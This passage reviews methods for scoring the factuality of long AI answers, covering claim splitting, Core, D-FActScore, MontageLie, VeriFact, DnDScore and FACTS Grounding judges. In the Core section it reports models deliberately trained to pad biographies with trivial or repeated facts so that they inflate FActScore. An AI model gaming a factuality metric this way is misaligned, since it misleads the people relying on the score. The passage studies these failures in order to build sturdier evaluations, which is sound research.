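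If sentences have no natural stopping point, an evaluator could choose whatever size is easiest to check. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, tried this. They define the size of a claim as

size = log₂(number of pieces of information)

so a claim with one piece has size 0, a claim with two has size 1, and a claim with four has size 2. Starting from single-fact claims that annotators had written for Min and colleagues' study, they joined pairs again and again until they had claims with sixteen pieces. They also split the single facts further, which gave partly trivial claims such as "String exists", about a poetry collection.

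They then measured a checker's confidence, the absolute difference between the probabilities it gives to "True" and "False". When given retrieved evidence, a Llama 3 model was most confident about single facts, an older Llama model about claims with two pieces, and a T5 model about claims with four. The T5 result means little in practice, because its confidence varied by only about 0.002 across all claim sizes, much less than that of the two Llama models.

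Lu and colleagues next trained a small network to decide whether to split each claim again, and rewarded it when splitting made the checker more confident. On claims with two or four pieces, confidence rose by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy rose by 0.12 for text from Perplexity AI, but for text from ChatGPT it rose little or not at all, and sometimes fell sharply. On ChatGPT claims with four pieces and retrieved evidence, the checker was more confident with the trained splitter than with FActScore's prompt (0.644 versus 0.616) but much less accurate (0.652 versus 0.844).

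Lu and colleagues attribute this to a checker that was too weak for ChatGPT's more complex claims. The way they combined verdicts may also have contributed. They accept a claim only if every piece passes, so each extra cut adds another chance of a mistaken rejection. On the four-piece ChatGPT claims, six combinations of older splitters and checking methods had an accuracy of exactly 0.835, which suggests that the checker was rejecting everything and that 83.5% of the claims were false. A splitter that leads to fewer rejections would then look worse on ChatGPT's mostly false claims and better on Perplexity AI's, most of which seem to have been true.

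The experiment does support the narrower point that a claim size suited to one checker may not suit another. An evaluator who upgrades the checker might therefore want to change the splitter too, but the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones, even for the same answers.

### Overlapping claims and padding

Claims can also overlap, which is a separate problem from their size. Suppose a splitter turns "She was an American actor" into "She was an actor" and "She was an American actor". If both are true, the evaluator counts her profession twice. The overlap also makes some mistakes lower the score more than others. The original sentence gets one fact wrong whether she was really a Canadian actor or an American singer, but one of the two claims is true in the first case and neither is in the second.

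Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, give a longer chain, about the astronaut Michael Collins:

- Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969.
- Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission.
- Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot.
- Michael Collins was a pilot.

If one of these claims is true, the ones below it must be true too. A wrong year would make one of the four false, and a wrong profession all four.

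Their remedy, Core, is a program that sits between the splitter and the checker and selects which claims to count. For each claim i, it sets xᵢ to 1 to keep the claim or 0 to drop it. It then looks for the selection that will

maximise Σ wᵢxᵢ, with xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or the reverse

The condition means that Core can keep only one claim from the Collins chain. A further condition requires a minimum share of the selected claims to follow from the sentences they came from. The weight wᵢ measures how informative a claim is:

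wᵢ = −log P(claim i, given a list of trivial facts)

For biographies, the trivial facts are statements such as "this person exists" and "this person breathes". A claim that is almost certain given these facts has a weight near zero, and a surprising one has a high weight. Core therefore keeps the longest of the four claims about Collins, which is the least probable. If all the weights were equal, it might keep any of the four. Only the selected claims count towards precision.

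The weights also prevent a model from getting credit by hedging in one way. A model with no information about how a coin landed could write that it landed heads and tails. Splitting this into "heads" and "tails" guarantees one true claim out of two. Core instead keeps the combined claim, which is false, so the score is zero.

To see how much padding can raise a score, Jiang and colleagues trained models to write biographies full of either trivial or repeated facts. The results for Mistral 7B, a small open model, were as follows.

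| Kind of biography | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |

GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 82.2% by writing trivial biographies, far above Mistral's score for normal ones. With Core, it scored 0.68%. In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in a set of biographies, then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but they never did with Core.

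These tests show that Core resists padding, but they don't show that its scores are right for ordinary text, because Jiang and colleagues had no human judgements of the correct precision to compare them with. When they used SAFE to score normal answers to medical questions, Core lowered precision from 83.4% to 71.3%. The answers may have contained many easy or overlapping claims, or Core may have dropped some that deserved to count. Core also needs a list of trivial facts for each subject, so someone has to decide which facts are too obvious to count.

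Core would not settle the dispute over Ada Holm either. Once each claim is self-contained, "Holm won the Lindqvist Prize for her research on glaciers" entails that she won the prize, and "Holm founded an institute in Tromsø with her Lindqvist Prize money" entails that she founded the institute. Core should keep these two longer claims along with her birthplace and birth year, so precision is still 2/4. Both false claims depend on her having won the prize, but neither entails the other, so the condition on overlap allows both. The true claim that she founded an institute would no longer be scored separately, because it is part of a false claim.

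### Is there a right set of claims?

Wanner and colleagues' Russell-based splitter and Core are both meant to produce a better list of claims. A philosophical argument from the 1970s suggests that no list is best in every respect. The argument arose from Karl Popper's attempt to explain how one false theory can be closer to the truth than another (*Truthlikeness*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001). Popper proposed comparing everything that follows from each theory. A theory would be closer to the truth if it had more true consequences without having more false ones, or fewer false consequences without losing any true ones.

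In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved that Popper's definition of closeness to the truth, which compares theories by their true and false consequences, can never rank one false theory above another. Adding a truth to a false theory always adds false consequences too. Suppose an answer states only that Holm won the Lindqvist Prize, which is false. Adding her true birthplace, Bergen, also adds the false consequence "Holm was born in Bergen and won the Lindqvist Prize".

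One repair is to count only simple statements and ignore combinations of them, much as atomic-claim scoring does. Miller objected that whether a statement is simple depends on the vocabulary. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Forecast A predicts cold, rainy and windy weather, and forecast B predicts cold, dry and still weather. A has one error and B has three.

We can now define two new words. Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. The actual weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. Forecast A predicts rain and wind without heat, so the weather it predicts is neither Minnesotan nor Arizonan. Forecast B predicts no heat, rain or wind, so its weather is both.

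| | Original words | Errors | New words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual weather | Hot, rainy, windy | | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | |
| Forecast A | Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Forecast B | Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

Forecast A's precision falls from 2/3 to zero, and forecast B's rises from zero to 2/3. Neither forecast has changed, and each set of words can be defined in terms of the other. The reversal happens because "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" both depend on the temperature, so A's single mistake about heat now makes three claims false, much as Holm's missing prize did.

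Logic alone does not determine that "rainy" is simple and "Minnesotan" is compound, because the definitions are symmetrical. Someone who grew up with the new words could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan", and "windy" in the same way from "Arizonan".

However, redescription cannot completely hide an error. Both forecasts contain at least one false claim in either vocabulary, so the all-correct rule would fail both. It would also fail the Holm answer under every row of the first table in this section. Miller's objection applies only to scores for partial truth.

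One reply is that some words correspond to real divisions in nature and others don't. On this view, heat and rain are real features of the weather, and "Minnesotan" is an artificial combination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the difficulty that nobody could estimate how close a theory is to the truth without knowing which words are natural. It suggests that evidence about which properties take part in causes and effects, for example, might help identify them.

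This reply gives an evaluator good reason to ignore vocabularies like Miller's, which no splitter is likely to produce anyway. It helps much less with the choices splitters do make. "The prize was for her research on glaciers" and "She researched glaciers" are both ordinary English about ordinary things, yet the score is 3/6 or 4/6 depending on which one the splitter writes.

When naturalness doesn't settle which list of claims to use, usefulness sometimes can. Someone compiling a list of prizewinners needs the claim about the prize, while someone looking for glacier researchers needs only the claim about her subject. Jiang and colleagues allow for this by letting users choose Core's weights. An evaluator's purpose can therefore be a reason to prefer one list of claims, although another purpose may justify a different score for the same answer.

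Tichý replied that the two vocabularies do not describe the same possibilities. Forecast A is one change away from the actual weather in the original words and three changes away in the new ones. If those distances are part of what the descriptions mean, the two error counts measure different things and do not conflict. The encyclopedia calls this unsatisfying as a defence of scientific progress, because two groups of forecasters could respond to the same evidence and end up at very different distances from the truth, with no common measure between them. Applied to factuality scores, Tichý's reply would make precision under VeriScore's splitter and precision under SAFE's separate quantities, so one model's 85% on the first could not be ranked against another model's 80% on the second.

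## What is missed when dependent claims are checked one at a time?

Most pipelines split an answer into claims and check each one alone. This is safe only if the answer means no more than its separate claims, but readers usually infer more. They assume that "she" refers to the same woman throughout, that events happened in the order described, and that an "if" in one sentence still applies in the next. Checking claims one at a time can't test these assumptions, so a pipeline can accept every claim in a misleading answer.

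### Biographies that merge two people

The biography of Dick Hanley mixes claims about a swimmer and a football figure of the same name. Its FActScore is 100%, because Wikipedia supports each claim for one man or the other. Replacing "he" with "Dick Hanley" doesn't help, because both men had that name.

Chiang and Lee propose a modified score, D-FActScore, that puts the claims into groups before checking them. Two claims belong to the same group if someone with no other knowledge of the subject would think that the paragraph is about one individual in both. The evaluator then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks every claim in the group against that page only:

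D-FActScore = claims supported by the page matched to their group ÷ all claims

All the claims about Hanley fall into one group because the paragraph reads like the life of one man. Whichever page the evaluator picks, the claims from the other man's page now fail. In another case, a model wrote about John Hemming, a historian and explorer, but took his school from one namesake and his physics degree from another. The FActScore was again 100%, and the D-FActScore was 71%.

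To measure how often this happens, Chiang and Lee built AmbigBio, a set of 500 names that Wikipedia lists as belonging to several people, 4.6 on average. For each name, they gave a model the five most relevant Wikipedia passages and asked for a biography based only on those. Three annotators then read 100 biographies from each of three models and counted how many people the facts were about and how many people a reader would think the text described.

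| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Drop in points | People a reader would see | People whose facts appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person with the same name. Llama almost always wrote a single biography that often mixed facts about several people. Llama scores 2.9 points higher than Tulu, the other open model, on FActScore because it tends to copy sentences from the passages, and copied sentences are easy to support. It scores 4.8 points lower on D-FActScore because Tulu is better at keeping facts about different people separate.

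An automatic version uses GPT-3.5 to group the claims and ChatGPT to check them. It ranks the three models in the same order as the annotators do on D-FActScore, but it is too lenient. It scores Llama at 86.4%, eight points above the annotators' figure, and so detects only about half of Llama's drop. The grouping seems to work well, since GPT-3.5's average count of people per biography was within 0.1 of the annotators' count for every model.

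Models did make these errors, but Chiang and Lee chose the names to provoke them, and the passages often covered more than one person. The drops therefore reflect the effect of ambiguous names, and scores for most biographies would presumably drop much less. Greater model size alone did not solve the problem in 2024. On all 500 names, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's automatic D-FActScore was less than half a point higher than the 13-billion-parameter model's.

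Such errors can have legal consequences. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls the problem entity conflation and reports that two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that a Munich court found Google's AI-generated summaries had falsely linked two local publishers to scams.

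D-FActScore is hard to apply outside Wikipedia. Each Wikipedia page covers one person, but an evaluator who searches the web must first work out which results are about the same person. Chiang and Lee give the example of a doctoral student's LinkedIn profile and a list of publications under the same name, which may not be the student's. Pipelines such as SAFE and VeriScore search the web for each claim separately, so they can count a namesake's page as support.

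Amatya and colleagues checked biography claims against the subject's own Wikipedia article instead of the web. Precision fell by about twenty points for the training methods that produce long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. Passages from the article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. A Wikipedia article leaves out a great deal that is true of its subject, which probably accounts for much of the fall, so these figures don't show how many of the claims that lost support were about someone else.

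### True events in a misleading order

Grouping claims by person does not catch errors in how the claims connect. Chiang and Lee acknowledge this with an example sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the "because" is wrong. D-FActScore, like FActScore, would give the sentence a perfect score if the splitter lists the two facts and drops the connection.

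A text can also suggest a false connection without any word like "because". Suppose that an inspector finds a crack in a bridge on Monday, the manager closes the bridge on Tuesday, and it collapses on Wednesday with nobody on it. Someone might write:

> The bridge collapsed. An inspector found a crack, and the manager closed the bridge.

The inspector found a crack, the manager closed the bridge, and the bridge collapsed, so all three claims are true. But a reader will think the manager closed the bridge only after it collapsed, when in fact the closure came first and may have saved lives.

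In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark of such texts called MontageLie, after film montage. Each misleading text combines events from a source text to tell a different story, without adding invented facts. The task is to distinguish these texts from truthful ones, and the benchmark has 1,303 instances at four levels of difficulty.

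The measure of success is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that an evaluator scores a randomly chosen truthful text higher than a randomly chosen misleading one, with ties counting as half. A perfect evaluator has an AUC of 100, and one that guesses has an AUC of 50.

| Evaluator | AUC |
|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.45 |
| The same model judging whole texts | 64.23 |
| DoveScore | 65.25 |

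FActScore's result follows almost entirely from its design. If a truthful and a misleading text contain the same events, a score that only counts supported events cannot distinguish them. The 64.23 figure is more informative because the model had the whole text, including the false order, and still ranked the misleading text above the truthful one in more than a third of comparisons. Basing a holistic grade on the whole text therefore isn't enough to catch this kind of error reliably.

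DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues propose as a fix, verifies the individual claims and also checks whether the text puts events in the same order as the source. In the bridge example, one could compare the events in pairs. The text correctly puts the crack before the closure but wrongly puts the collapse before both, so two of the three pairs are wrong.

DoveScore's AUC is nearly 15 points higher than FActScore's, so the order of events carries information that a list of facts leaves out. DoveScore beats the model that judged whole texts by only one point, but unlike a single grade, it lets an evaluator see which events are out of order.

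Even a perfect check on order would miss some false causes. "The manager closed the bridge, so it collapsed" states a false cause but has the two events in the right order. The checker also has to compare the order of events that a text implies, which isn't always the order of its sentences. "The bridge collapsed on Wednesday. The manager had closed it the day before" begins with the later event, but readers would still understand that the closure came first.

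MontageLie contains texts that a language model wrote to defeat evaluators. It shows that claim-level scores can miss a false story completely, but it can't show how often models produce such stories by accident. The AUC figures are from 2025, and a current model judging whole texts would probably score above 64.

Checking larger units can also miss errors, as an example in *CREDENCE* (2026) shows. Two sentences from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, both state that a gene variant has two effects on nerve cells. One adds that this causes the cells to degenerate, and the other that it delays their degeneration. A checker that judged each sentence whole accepted both, although they contradict each other, apparently because the evidence for the two shared effects outweighed the one word that differed. After the sentences were split, the checker accepted one version of the last claim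 and rejected the other. Splitting can therefore help with checking causes, provided that the causal statement is kept as a claim to check.

### Conditions and connections that splitting removes

Splitters often leave out context that a claim needs to be understood correctly. In their work on VeriFact, Liu and colleagues studied 451 claims that SAFE's extractor had produced from answers by GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B to 14 real user requests. Four annotators read every claim and marked it as incomplete if it needed something from the rest of the answer to keep its original meaning.

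They found that 12.68% of the claims were incomplete. The three main types were as follows, with a small remainder of other kinds.

| What is missing | Share of incomplete claims | Example of an incomplete claim | What the answer had included |
|---|---|---|---|
| A condition or source | 51% | "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more." | This would happen if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. |
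| A clear reference | 38% | "They reduce emissions." | "They" are sustainable aviation fuels. |
| The other half of a comparison | 6% | "SAFs reduce emissions by 80%." | The comparison is with jet fuels. |

In the gold example, a checker may find no evidence that gold could lose half its value, or may find analysts who predict the opposite, and mark the claim as unsupported. But the model's claim was only about what would happen if people stopped buying gold jewellery.

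The annotators also looked for relations of time or cause that appeared in the answer but in none of the extracted claims. They found an average of 1.24 per answer, compared with 24.5 claims that SAFE extracted. In the gold answer, the word "making" linked a cause to its effect, but SAFE extracted no claim about the link. Such a relation gets no verdict, so it doesn't affect the score whether it is true or false.

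Unlike MontageLie, this study used answers that were not deliberately made difficult. It is small, though, and its labels lean towards finding problems because Liu and colleagues counted a claim as incomplete if even one annotator was confident that it was. The true share of incomplete claims could be somewhat lower, and it probably varies by subject, since biographies contain few conditions and financial or medical answers contain many.

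VeriFact repairs SAFE's list of claims before checking it. Three language models look for incomplete claims, and a claim counts as incomplete if any of them flags it. To find missing relations, VeriFact first marks the stretches of the answer whose words appear in none of the claims. The three models then identify which stretches express a relation of time or cause that the list lacks. Finally, a model rewrites the incomplete claims and adds a new claim for each missing relation.

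Accepting a flag from any one of the three models produces false alarms, but these do little damage if the rewritten claim is still correct. The program also misses less this way. Together, the models found 89% of the incomplete claims that annotators had identified and 85% of the missing relations.

Liu and colleagues tested VeriFact's repair on answers that they had chosen because SAFE had particular trouble with them. GPT-4o judged 56.7% of SAFE's claims to be incomplete because they lacked context, compared with 22.5% of VeriFact's, and the number of missing relations fell from 1.22 to 0.76 per answer. GPT-4o might have favoured VeriFact, because it was also one of the three models that VeriFact used to find problems. But only 26.3% of claims were incomplete in a version without GPT-4o, so most of the improvement seems to be real.

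When annotators completed incomplete claims by hand, the verdict changed for 24.9% of them. Supported claims became less common and contradicted ones more common, so incomplete claims tend to make models look more truthful than they are. If the same share applied to the 12.68% of claims that were incomplete in the first study, about 3% of all claims would get a different verdict. That would probably not change an average score much, but it could matter a lot for an answer whose main point is conditional.

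*ConflictScore* (2026), which measures how models deal with conflicting evidence, describes the same difficulty with exceptions. A statement that includes its own exceptions may look properly qualified when kept whole but like several unsupported claims when split. The paper suggests having a model merge related statements into one qualified claim before scoring, which is the reverse of what most splitters do.

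Stronger judges may still miss dropped qualifications. *FACTWASH* (2026) studies programs that rewrite text as short notes for an AI system's memory and sometimes turn a rumour into a fact. A person and then a language model judged whether each note would mislead someone who read it later. Among notes that a program had actually produced, the model missed 14 of the 20 that the person had flagged, although nearly all the notes it did flag were real problems. Replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 narrowed the gap between the model's judgments and the person's but did not close it.

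The model's explanations suggest why. It tended to pass a note because the "core fact" had survived, even though the question was whether the note would mislead. It did much better on notes worded to deceive, catching nearly twice as many as *FACTWASH*'s own detector did. Success on a benchmark of deliberate tricks may therefore be a poor predictor of how well a judge handles less obvious omissions in ordinary text.

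### What happens when context goes back in

An evaluator who wants to keep claims separate has to restore some of their lost context. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) examines how much to restore. Its opening example is an answer about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson, which states that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim identifies her only by name, it appears true because evidence about a different Ann Jansson supports it. Adding "the Swedish footballer" after her name prevents this mistake.

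But the rewriter could go on to add her date of birth and the club she played for. Now a page on the right woman would fail to support the claim if it omitted her birthday. Gunjal and Durrett therefore set two conditions for a good rewrite, which they call a molecular fact. It must have the same meaning alone as the original claim had in the answer, and among the rewrites that achieve this, it should be the one that the most documents fully support:

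choose the rewrite m that maximises |E(m)|

where E(m) is the set of documents that support everything in m. The first condition calls for more detail and the second for less. In practice nobody can count every supporting document, so their method asks a language model whether it knows of several people with the name. If so, the model adds one distinguishing detail, such as a profession.

One test of the risk of adding too much context to a claim used 812 claims from ChatGPT answers. For example, "The album was released in 2018" might become "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018", which also asserts that the album is a compilation. For such rewrites, GPT-4 wrote an artificial article that supported the original claim but not the addition. If a checker accepted the original and rejected the rewrite, an evaluator would wrongly conclude that the release date was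 unsupported.

Gunjal and Durrett found this failure in 1.7% of all claims with SAFE's rewriting prompt and 9.6% with a simpler one, not counting additions the claim needed. In a biography of 40 claims, that would be about one claim with SAFE's prompt and four with the simpler one. The claims came from a real model, but the evidence was not real, so these figures estimate how many claims are vulnerable, and fewer would fail against ordinary sources.

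A second experiment tested the risk of adding too little to a claim, using 726 claims from ambiguous biographies that Chiang and Lee collected. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and was based on the right person's page.

| Form of the claim | All claims | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic claim, no rewriting | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% |
| SAFE's rewriting | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% |
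| Molecular fact | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% |
| Simple rewriting prompt | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% |

Every kind of rewriting helped. The simple prompt had the highest overall accuracy, but it also added too much most often in the first experiment. Molecular facts were the best at exposing unsupported claims, although the checker still got more than 60% of these claims wrong. Extra context reduces confusion between namesakes but is far from eliminating it.

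Rewriting claims also makes it unclear what a verdict is about. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) illustrates this with an invented biography of Quentin Tarantino. One sentence calls him one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema, decades before he was born. The date is the only error, but the score depends on when context is added to the claims.

| Procedure | Resulting claims | True claims |
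|---|---|---|
| Split only | He was a director; he worked in 1930s cinema; he was highly influential in directing | 2 of 3 |
| Split, then add context | The same three claims, each now mentioning the 1930s | 0 of 3 |
| Add context, then split | The first three claims with his full name, plus "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker" | 3 of 4 |

Adding context after splitting puts the wrong date in every claim. Adding it before splitting creates an extra claim that he is an American filmmaker. The program may produce that claim again for each sentence it rewrites, and each repetition raises the score.

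To avoid both problems, DnDScore gives the checker two versions of each claim. The checker sees the source document and the rewritten claim, labelled as context, and then judges whether the short claim is true. One short claim about the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera was "He began his wrestling career". The rewrite gave him the real name of a different wrestler. The checker rejected the rewritten claim on its own, but with DnDScore it correctly accepted the short claim.

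Wanner and colleagues applied these procedures to the biographies, written by 12 models, that they had used to compare splitters. "One step" in the table below means DnD, a single prompt that returns each claim in both versions. The middle column shows scores from the usual check, and the last column shows scores when the checker also receives context.

| Procedure | FActScore | DnDScore |
|---|---|---|
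| Split only, with the original sentence as DnDScore's context | 33.0% | 41.5% |
| Split, then add context | 46.0% | 46.4% |
| Add context, then split | 44.6% | 61.5% |
| One step, judging the rewritten claims for FActScore | 47.7% | 51.6% |

The scores range from 33.0% to 61.5% for identical text. Scores from the five splitting prompts differed by only 2.3 points, so at least with this checker, how context is handled affects the score far more than the choice of splitting prompt.

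Adding context mostly raised the scores, which is surprising because it exposed errors in the Hanley and Jansson cases. With DnD, about 16% of claims changed from false to true when the checker judged the rewritten version instead of the short one, and only about 3% changed from true to false. In nearly half of the claims that became true, the rewrite had replaced a pronoun with a name, as when "She has appeared in several television series" was rewritten to name Susan Sarandon. The checker was a small Llama model, and it evidently had trouble with "she" even though the prompt named the subject. Context might raise the scores much less with a stronger checker.

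The changes from accepted to rejected look more like Hanley's case. The checker accepted "The sitcom featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor" but rejected the version that named the sitcom as *The Matt Payne Show*, in which he was not the lead. Context is supposed to reveal such errors, but they were a small minority in this experiment.

DnDScore's own results are even more one-sided. Compared with judging the short claims alone, DnDScore changed 16.5% of verdicts from false to true and 0.48% from true to false. Some of these changes must come from the same help with pronouns. But the context comes from the answer being tested, and the prompt includes no warning that it may be false. If a checker reads that Tarantino was an influential director of the 1930s and then has to decide whether he worked in 1930s cinema, it might repeat what it has just read. Wanner and colleagues did not compare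 the scores with human verdicts, so their results don't show whether 33.0% or 61.5% is closer to the biographies' real precision.

In the Ada Holm example, DnDScore should at least separate the true and false parts of a sentence. Given "Ada Holm founded an institute in Tromsø with her Lindqvist Prize money" as context, a good checker would accept that she founded an institute but reject the claims that she won the prize and that prize money paid for the institute. An evaluator would then know what each verdict refers to, but would still have to decide whether the mistake about the prize should count as one false claim or several.

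## What does a holistic grade measure, and when is it more accurate?

A holistic grade gives the whole answer a single verdict, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether Ada Holm's missing prize counts as one error or several. A judge, usually a language model, reads the question, the answer and the evidence, and follows a rubric, a set of instructions on what makes an answer good. It returns a verdict such as "accurate" or "inaccurate", and the evaluator reports the share of answers that passed. Because the judge sees the whole text, it could also notice a false connection between true claims, although a model that judged whole texts on MontageLie often failed to.

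The meaning of this share depends on the rule used to reach each verdict. A judge might fail an answer for any error, pass it if most of it is right, or also require it to be complete. Rubrics usually state a rule, but models and people don't always follow it.

### How FACTS Grounding grades a response

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, tests whether a model can write a long response that stays within a supplied document. People wrote its 1,719 prompts (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). Each prompt contains a document, a request, such as a question or a call for a summary, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents cover fields such as finance, medicine and law. They average 2,500 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the longest have 32,000.

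The judge decides whether the document supports the response, using the all-correct rule, except that greetings and the like need no support. Like factual precision, this rule alone would reward a model for saying almost nothing. Asked why a company's revenue fell, a model could reply that "the company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", which is safe but useless. A second prompt therefore asks whether the response addresses the request, and a response that doesn't counts as inaccurate:

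score = responses that pass both checks ÷ all responses

The benchmark uses several judge models, partly because Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own responses about 3% higher than other models' responses. In the first version, the second check lowered most scores by a few points but moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, FACTS Grounding v2, which keeps the same prompts but uses new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and a slightly different judging prompt. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), it is one of four benchmarks in a suite, and the data-science platform Kaggle keeps the private prompts and tests the models. At launch in December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest Grounding score, 74.2%, ahead of GPT-5 at 69.6% and the newer Gemini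 3 Pro at 69.0%.

These percentages depend heavily on the judges. Cheng and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 320 responses. The raters considered about 79% of the responses grounded in the document. The shares below follow from the judges' published precision and recall.

| Judge | Grounded responses accepted | Ungrounded responses accepted | All responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
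| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 83% | 51% | 77% |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 73% | 32% | 64% |
| GPT-5, old prompt | 93% | 72% | 88% |

The new prompt made GPT-5 much better at catching ungrounded responses, but also much more likely to reject grounded ones. On these responses, the change of wording alone would lower the score by 24 points. The two current judges together would give a score of about 70%, compared with 79% from human raters. A score of 70% on FACTS Grounding therefore shouldn't be taken to mean that 30% of a model's responses contain an unsupported claim. The score is more useful for comparing models scored by the same judges.

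A judge that gives a single verdict may still have checked the parts of the response separately. To choose prompts for the first version, Jacovi and colleagues tested seven on about 400 human-labelled responses. One simply asked whether the response was accurate. Others told the judge to go through it sentence by sentence, and the best prompt for each judge was one of these.

| Judge | Ungrounded responses accepted, one overall question | Ungrounded responses accepted, best sentence-by-sentence prompt |
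|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 32% |

Judges asked the overall question accepted nearly every response. Checking each sentence made them stricter, though GPT-4o then also rejected 17% of the grounded responses, up from 1%. GPT-4o still accepted 87% of ungrounded responses when it only had to label each sentence. The prompt that reduced this to 32% also required it to quote a passage supporting each sentence. The improvement is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Jacovi and colleagues picked each judge's best prompt using the same responses, but it is too large for that choice to explain all of it.

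### Do people apply the all-correct rule?

Developers usually choose judges by how well they agree with people, so it matters which rule people follow. Summarisation benchmarks, which call a text faithful if its source supports it, generally assume the all-correct rule. But most record only one human label per summary, so readers can't tell whether the annotator checked every sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators often pass a summary because most of it is right.

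To test this, they had five open models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families judge each sentence as 1 (faithful) or 0 (unfaithful), then took the minimum and the mean of each summary's scores. The minimum is 0 if any sentence fails, which is the all-correct rule. The mean is the share of sentences that pass. A summary with two faithful sentences and one unfaithful one has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. If annotators follow the all-correct rule and the judges are accurate, the human labels should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean.

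The correlations below are for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the five judges.

| Benchmark | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | Judges for which the mean did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

The mean matched the human labels better for every judge on two benchmarks and for three of five judges on the others, where most differences were small compared with their margins of error. All correlations in the table are below 0.5, so neither rule predicts the human labels very well.

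Errors by the judges could produce the same pattern. One false alarm lowers the minimum to 0 but the mean only slightly, so a noisy judge can make the mean look better even if annotators are strict. Zhang and colleagues calculated how often a judge could be wrong before its errors became a possible explanation. The limit was 17.5% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other, and any error rate below 50% was within the limit on the other two benchmarks. They then labelled the sentences of 100 summaries by hand, and every judge stayed within the limits. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark.

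This calculation assumes that every sentence in a benchmark has the same chance of being faithful, regardless of the other sentences in its summary, and that the judge's mistakes are also independent of one another. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. A summariser that misinterprets an article will probably get several sentences wrong, and a judge that misinterprets it may wrongly flag several faithful sentences.

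The manual audit needs fewer assumptions. Zhang and colleagues looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which each of the five judges flagged at least one sentence, not necessarily the same one. These made up 2% of the summaries labelled faithful on AggreFact-CNN, 7% on DiverSumm, 14% on HaluEval and 40% on AggreFact-Other. An annotator reread up to 25 of them from each benchmark, focusing on the sentences that all five judges had flagged, and confirmed that 61 of those 78 sentences were unfaithful. The errors included invented content, wrong names and overstatements.

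The audit is good evidence that text labeled "faithful" can contain real errors, but it doesn't show why annotators give it that label. An annotator who overlooks a wrong date gives the same label as one who notices it and decides it doesn't matter, though only the second is deliberately averaging.

The two benchmarks with the most consistent results, AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, both have problems. On AggreFact-Other, the annotator set aside 54% of the sampled sentences as fragments or unclear. Based on the remaining sentences, only 4% of summaries mixed faithful and unfaithful sentences, whereas the judges found such a mixture in 47%. If mixed summaries are that rare, the minimum and the mean should be almost identical, and much of the difference between them must come from the judges or from badly split sentences. In HaluEval, many of the confirmed errors were website boilerplate in reference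 summaries from a news dataset, so some "faithful" labels may reflect where a summary came from rather than an annotator's overall impression of it.

However, a small difference between the correlations doesn't show that labels follow the strict rule. In a simulation of AggreFact-CNN with perfect judges, the mean's correlation was only 0.03 higher even when 60% of the labels came from averaging.

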